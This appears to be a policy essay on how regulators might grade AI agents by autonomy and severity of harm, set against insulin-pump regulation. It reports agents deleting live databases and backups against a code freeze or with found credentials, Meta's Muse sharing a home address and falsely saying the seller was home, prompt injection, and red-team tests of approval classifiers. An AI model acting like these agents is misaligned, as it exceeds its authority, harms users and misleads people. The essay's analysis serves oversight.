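| Suggests newsletters to archive | 500 | 50% | 1 | 250 |
| Archives newsletters by itself | 500 | 0% | 1 | 500 |
| Suggests changes to an epilepsy drug | 20 | 80% | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Changes the drug dose by itself | 20 | 0% | 10,000 | 200,000 |

The grading rule ranks the two newsletter systems correctly against each other, and does the same for the two drug systems. But it would rate the system that archives newsletters as riskier than the one that gives drug advice, even though the drug advice does 80 times as much harm. Grading by severity alone would also fail, because it would give both drug systems the same grade.

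Adding the two grades is no better. Suppose a regulator gives each system 0 to 3 points for autonomy and 0 to 3 for severity. The system that archives newsletters scores 3 + 0 and the one that gives drug advice scores 0 + 3, so both total 3. A regulator needs to keep both grades visible, as the FDA's chart for generative AI does.

Regulators may be able to judge how severe a harm would be before they know who will use a system. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* finds that severity depends largely on the advice and is clear from the text alone. Whether the advice poses any risk depends on the user. A regulator could therefore set a general severity grade for advice about stopping epilepsy drugs, but the developer would have to find out whether a particular user takes them.

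Defenders of the rule can reply that automation also increases the number of actions. An agent can repeat a small mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas a person following advice usually acts once and may see the result before acting again. This is a good reason to limit how much an agent can do in a day, but advice still isn't safe, because a popular chatbot can give the same bad advice to thousands of people at once.

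They can also argue that strict rules for serious advice would take help away from people who have nowhere else to go. Someone without a doctor may be better off with imperfect advice than with none. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* acknowledges that chatbots can seem like an accessible alternative where health systems are overstretched, but it also reports unsafe answers, such as a recommendation that infants drink water.

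Both concerns are reasons to grade systems first by how severe their harm could be, and then to compare those with similar consequences by whether a human stands between advice and action. The email agent might need only an undo button and a daily limit. A chatbot that advises people to change essential drugs would need evidence of how often it is wrong and how often users follow its wrong advice. Software that changed the doses itself would need stronger evidence.

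## Why a general-purpose agent is harder to grade than an insulin pump

A regulator who grades a system by how much harm it could do has to know in advance what the system might do. This is fairly easy with an insulin controller, which uses approved sensors to measure one variable and approved pumps to give one drug in response. Its maker states what it is for, and doctors know what too much or too little insulin does to a patient.

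Personal AI agents have almost none of these features. OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "built to handle everything". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that they can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems. Reynar (2026) explains in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that each one has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, including email. Since November, some users' Dots have also been able to buy things.

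| What a regulator needs to know | Control-IQ | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Give more insulin, less insulin or none | Whatever its computer, browser and connected apps allow |
| What it responds to | Glucose readings and a few user entries | Emails, files, web pages and messages |
| What it connects to | Sensors and pumps that meet FDA's standards | More than 4,000 apps, plus websites |
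| What it is for | Managing diabetes | Almost any task on a computer |
| How it can hurt someone | Low or high blood glucose | Depends on the task |
| How to tell if it worked | HbA1c and time in range | Depends on what the user wanted |

The number of apps an agent can connect to is enough to rule out complete testing. Any two of 4,000 apps could interact unexpectedly, and there are almost 8 million pairs.

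A general-purpose agent's lack of an intended use is a bigger problem for device-style regulation, because a device's class depends on its intended use. But a company that sold an agent only for paying invoices could describe its use, possible errors and limits about as precisely as a pump maker can.

### Three agents that went too far

In July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community for software founders. The user had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Digital Applied's *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), the agent ignored 11 warnings in capital letters. The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, so it did not block the command.

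In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS when it found a credential in the company's code. It used the credential to reach the live database and deleted both the database and its backups, according to Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*. Assigning the routine task did not amount to approving the deletion. The deletion took nine seconds, so even a person watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it.

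The third case involved Muse, Meta's personal agent. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let it handle a keyboard sale on Facebook Marketplace in September 2026. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed on a price, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived with his wife and daughter, Muse replied that Robb was there, although he was not. The buyer gave up after 20 minutes. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Robb had turned on a standing setting that let Muse answer messages, but expected it to ask again before anyone visited.

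In all three cases, a person had given the agent a task or set a limit in advance, but nothing made it wait before the harmful step. Similar reports keep appearing. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that also deleted a year of lecture notes. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security. Its count, like the reports of sensor injuries, does not show how often failures happen.

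### From advice to action in one task

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dots agent that notices a TV its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The agent checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. It first provides information, then in effect recommends a refund, and finally acts. Under FDA's proposed chart for generative AI, a medical product that did the same would move through at least two levels in a few minutes.

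Omnipod 5 also combines advice with automatic action, but its engineers fixed which doses it recommends and which it delivers automatically. Dots users decide what the agent may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Two people can therefore have the same product at different levels of autonomy, and either can change the level later.

A regulator could grade a general-purpose agent by the most autonomous thing it can do. This is the cautious choice, but it would put nearly every such agent in the top grade, including one whose owner only uses it to summarize the news. If the regulator instead graded the agent by what it usually does, a rare but dangerous action would hardly affect the grade.

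### Small permissions that add up

Robb listed a keyboard for sale online, entered his address as the pickup location and let Muse answer messages. Each step was sensible, but together they gave the agent everything it needed to invite a stranger to his building at night, which Robb had never agreed to.

Robb says he never gave Muse permission to share the address with buyers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes Guardian reporting. Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) reports that when the story broke, it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorization it already had. Either case is a problem for a grading scheme. A grade based on Muse's settings would have been wrong if Muse exceeded its permissions, and if it stayed within them, the settings did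 not make clear to Robb what he was agreeing to.

An insulin controller partly solves this problem by accounting for insulin that is still working. An agent could similarly track how much money it has spent this week. An address, a price and permission to reply are much harder to add up, because the danger comes from their combination and not from the amount.

### When reading has consequences

When a user isn't working with a Dots agent, the agent can read connected apps in the background to look for ways to help. OpenAI gives it read-only tools for this work, so it cannot change anything in those apps while doing it. This is a useful safeguard. An agent that had to ask before reading each email would be of little help.

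Even reading can change what an agent is able to do. The PocketOS agent was only scanning code when it found a credential that let it delete a database. A regulator could have correctly graded the scan itself as harmless and still missed that it would give the agent this ability.

An agent that only reads data can also permanently affect a user's privacy. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the account's whole transaction history within seconds. The user can later withdraw access, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

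Searching the web also sends information out. Suppose an employee's agent looks for a divorce lawyer while signed in to a work account. It has not bought or changed anything, but the employer's records may now include the search. A glucose sensor can take a reading without revealing anything to a stranger, so device regulators have had less reason to treat measurement as an action.

### One agent's advice, another agent's instruction

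The man who came to buy Robb's keyboard could get tired of waiting and go home. If he had also used an agent, it might have treated Muse's message that Robb was home as confirmation and sent a deposit. Muse would only have supplied information, and the buyer's agent would only have followed a rule to pay once the seller was ready, without either person judging whether the message was true.

The makers could grade their agents separately and both be right. Muse's reply would rank low on a scale of autonomy if a person read it before paying, as people usually have with sellers' messages. But the reply has a different effect when software acts on it, and Muse's maker may be unable to tell whether a person or software is receiving it.

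Errors can also build up along a chain. Suppose five agents pass a task from one to the next, each gets its part right 98% of the time, and none corrects another's mistakes. The chance that the whole task is right is:

0.98⁵ ≈ 90%

About one task in ten therefore goes wrong, even though each agent fails only once in 50 tasks. A person checking the work between two of the agents could catch some of these errors, and so could an agent assigned to look for them.

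FDA's rules for connected insulin devices set standards for each part and require the companies to divide responsibility. This works because a pump maker knows which controllers will command its pump. But two agents that interact on a marketplace may belong to companies that have never had any contact.

### Adding a button to earn a lower grade

Makers of agents could design around a grade, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce feared with FDA's chart, and they could do it very easily. In Claude Code, the user presses Shift+Tab to switch the agent between asking before most actions and having a second AI model review them instead, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. A company could submit the version that asks, get a lenient grade and leave the switch in place.

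Many users turn off permission prompts. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a week of data from Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. In that week, 13.4% of sessions began with approvals turned off entirely. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of those requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started without permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people using the command-line version of Claude Code had written rules that automatically allowed some commands, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

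A grade based on the approval button would therefore describe the product as its maker shipped it, even though many people use it differently. A regulator could ask for usage data like these and grade the product by its common settings, but the grade would then depend partly on customers' choices.

Before a Dots agent buys something, ChatGPT Wallet shows the user the items, the total and the card, and the user approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The agent never sees the real card number. This approval may catch more mistakes than most, because a person can judge a shopping list more easily than a line of code. But the scan only proves that the right person approved the purchase, and that person may not have read the total.

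Each approval also leaves a record of what the user allowed. Google's payment system for agents keeps similar records. If the parties disagree about a transaction, these can show what each of them saw. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that the records don't help when an agent buys something its user did not approve.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that OpenAI wants users, over time, to let their agents make purchases without approving each one, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A regulator that had given the wallet a low grade because a person approves every purchase would then have to decide whether the limits were an adequate substitute for that approval.

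### Instructions from strangers

An agent reads text that other people wrote, and some of them may want to misuse the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. A bad input can therefore change a general-purpose agent's task, while a false glucose reading can only make an insulin pump's controller give the wrong dose.

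The keyboard's buyer only had to ask where to collect it, and Muse gave him the address. He was honest, but a burglar could have asked the same question.

Agents are getting better at resisting deliberate attacks. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios, ten times each, that could have led to fraud or stolen data if they succeeded. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions, but 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode.

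This is a strong result for the Claude models, but repeating a scenario ten times provides less evidence than testing ten different ones. By the rule of thumb used earlier for insulin trials, attacks that failed in all 72 scenarios could still succeed in up to 3/72, or about 4%, of similar ones. Trajectory Labs also developed the attacks against an older Claude model. A criminal would keep adjusting an attack until it worked on the current one, so a regulator should give more weight to tests in which the attackers can adapt.

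### Updates that reach everyone at once

A developer can change an agent after a regulator has graded it, and the change may remove a human step. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, though users who had already chosen another default could keep it. In auto mode, software took over reviewing most actions from the user. Anthropic's evidence suggests that this made the product safer, but a grade based on human steps would have become stricter.

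An update can also introduce a flaw for all users at the same time. Muse had 3 million downloads within about a week of its release. Suppose an update caused serious harm to 1 user in 10,000. A trial with 300 people would probably miss it:

chance that nobody in the trial is harmed: (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

people harmed if all 3 million get the update: 3,000,000/10,000 = 300

Insulin systems have the same weakness, as Tandem's 2025 software recall showed. But a pump maker must either get FDA's permission for significant changes or make them under a plan that FDA has already agreed to. Agent developers can usually release an update whenever they like.

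### Grading each action

Since an agent's autonomy can vary within a single task, a regulator or developer could grade its actions instead. Adwave, an advertising company, does this for its own agents:

| Type of action | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Searching email, checking a calendar | Runs freely |
| Low-risk changes | Drafting an email, saving an image | Runs, and the system logs it |
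| External actions | Sending an email, changing an advertising budget | Needs approval or a standing rule that the user wrote |
| Irreversible or financial actions | Spending money, deleting data | Always needs a person |

Adwave enforces these rules at the only network connection out of the agent's workspace, not through instructions to the model. This is much better than SaaStr's code freeze because an agent that ignores its instructions still cannot bypass the rules. No setting turns off the last rule, which could have saved the PocketOS database if the deletion request had needed to pass through a connection like this.

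However, the categories overlap. Raising an advertising budget counts as an external action, although it also spends money. Adwave gives the example of a standing rule that always allows budget increases under $50 a day. Suppose an agent raises a daily budget by $49 every day for 30 days, and each increase takes effect immediately:

increase in the daily budget by day 30: 30 × $49 = $1,470

total extra spending: $49 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = $22,785

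The agent would have followed the rule every time. A cap on the total would fix this example, but someone has to think of it first. Grading actions one at a time also does little about the kind of combination that caught Robb, or about reading that looks harmless but uncovers a credential.

The same action can be safe or dangerous depending on the circumstances. Uploading code to a company's private storage is routine, but uploading it to a public site could expose trade secrets. Auto mode therefore checks where the code is going before it allows the upload. Anthropic describes an internal case in which a report failed to upload to a company drive and Claude tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

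A classifier can take such details into account, but it makes mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode for two weeks, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Across the two sets of attacks, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the classifier should miss a smaller share of ordinary errors.

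### Narrow permissions

A developer can also limit what an agent can access. An agent that can access only one folder cannot delete a database elsewhere, whatever it tries to do. A regulator can test such a limit without predicting every task, so it is the closest equivalent to an insulin controller's short list of possible actions.

The main drawback of restricting an agent's access is inconvenience. Anthropic describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users who find this tiresome may grant broad access instead. Companies also have a reason to encourage broad access, since an agent can do more for a user if it can read their email, calendar and bank account.

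Permissions can fail without the user changing anything. The agent at PocketOS got into the live database without anyone granting it access, because the code contained a working credential. To know what the agent could reach, a developer would have had to search for forgotten credentials as well as read the list of permissions.

Other companies can also limit what an agent does. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, Constantin reports. These blocks apply however the user has configured the agent, but they also stop purchases the user has approved. Fraud detection systems can also block approved purchases, so OpenAI has published advice to help businesses let its agents through.

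### Limits on what cannot be undone

Digital Applied argues that an agent should ask before taking an irreversible action and otherwise act without asking. Anthropic's auto mode is similarly designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session.

But whether someone can undo an action often depends on what happens next. Deleting a database is reversible if there is a backup, but the PocketOS agent deleted the backups too. An agent that assessed each deletion separately might have judged the first one reversible. Like the payee list in the invoice example, backups are a safeguard only if the agent cannot change them.

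Irreversible actions also vary widely in importance, so a grade has to account for severity as well as reversibility. Most emails cannot be unsent, but a note thanking a colleague for lunch does not need review. Anthropic combined the two when it assessed past sessions on a scale from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Giving out a home address would be hard to place on that scale, because it cannot be undone but the harm depends on who receives the address.

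### Testing again after an update

If an agent changes, its developer can repeat the tests. Retesting would catch some of the problems that updates introduce, including new errors like those Apollo found after Anthropic strengthened its classifier. A regulator would have to decide which changes were large enough to require retesting, and could use FDA's change plans for insulin software as an example.

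The pace of updates is a serious obstacle. Trajectory Labs tested the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that were available on July 17, 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of its approval system, which could have changed the results. Automated tests can keep up with weekly updates, but studies of how people respond to an agent usually can't.

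A developer could reduce the damage from a missed flaw by giving each update to a few users first. In the example above, releasing the update to 1% of Muse's 3 million users would harm about three people instead of 300, if the developer noticed the problem and stopped there. This works well for deleted files, which people tend to report quickly, but less well for a leaked address or a bad investment, where the harm may not appear until everyone has the update.

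Developers also need to know that something has changed before they can retest for it. A website can rearrange its checkout page, an app can add a function, or a user can connect an agent to another account, without the developer releasing an update. A pump maker controls most changes to its product, whereas much of what determines an agent's behavior is outside its developer's control.
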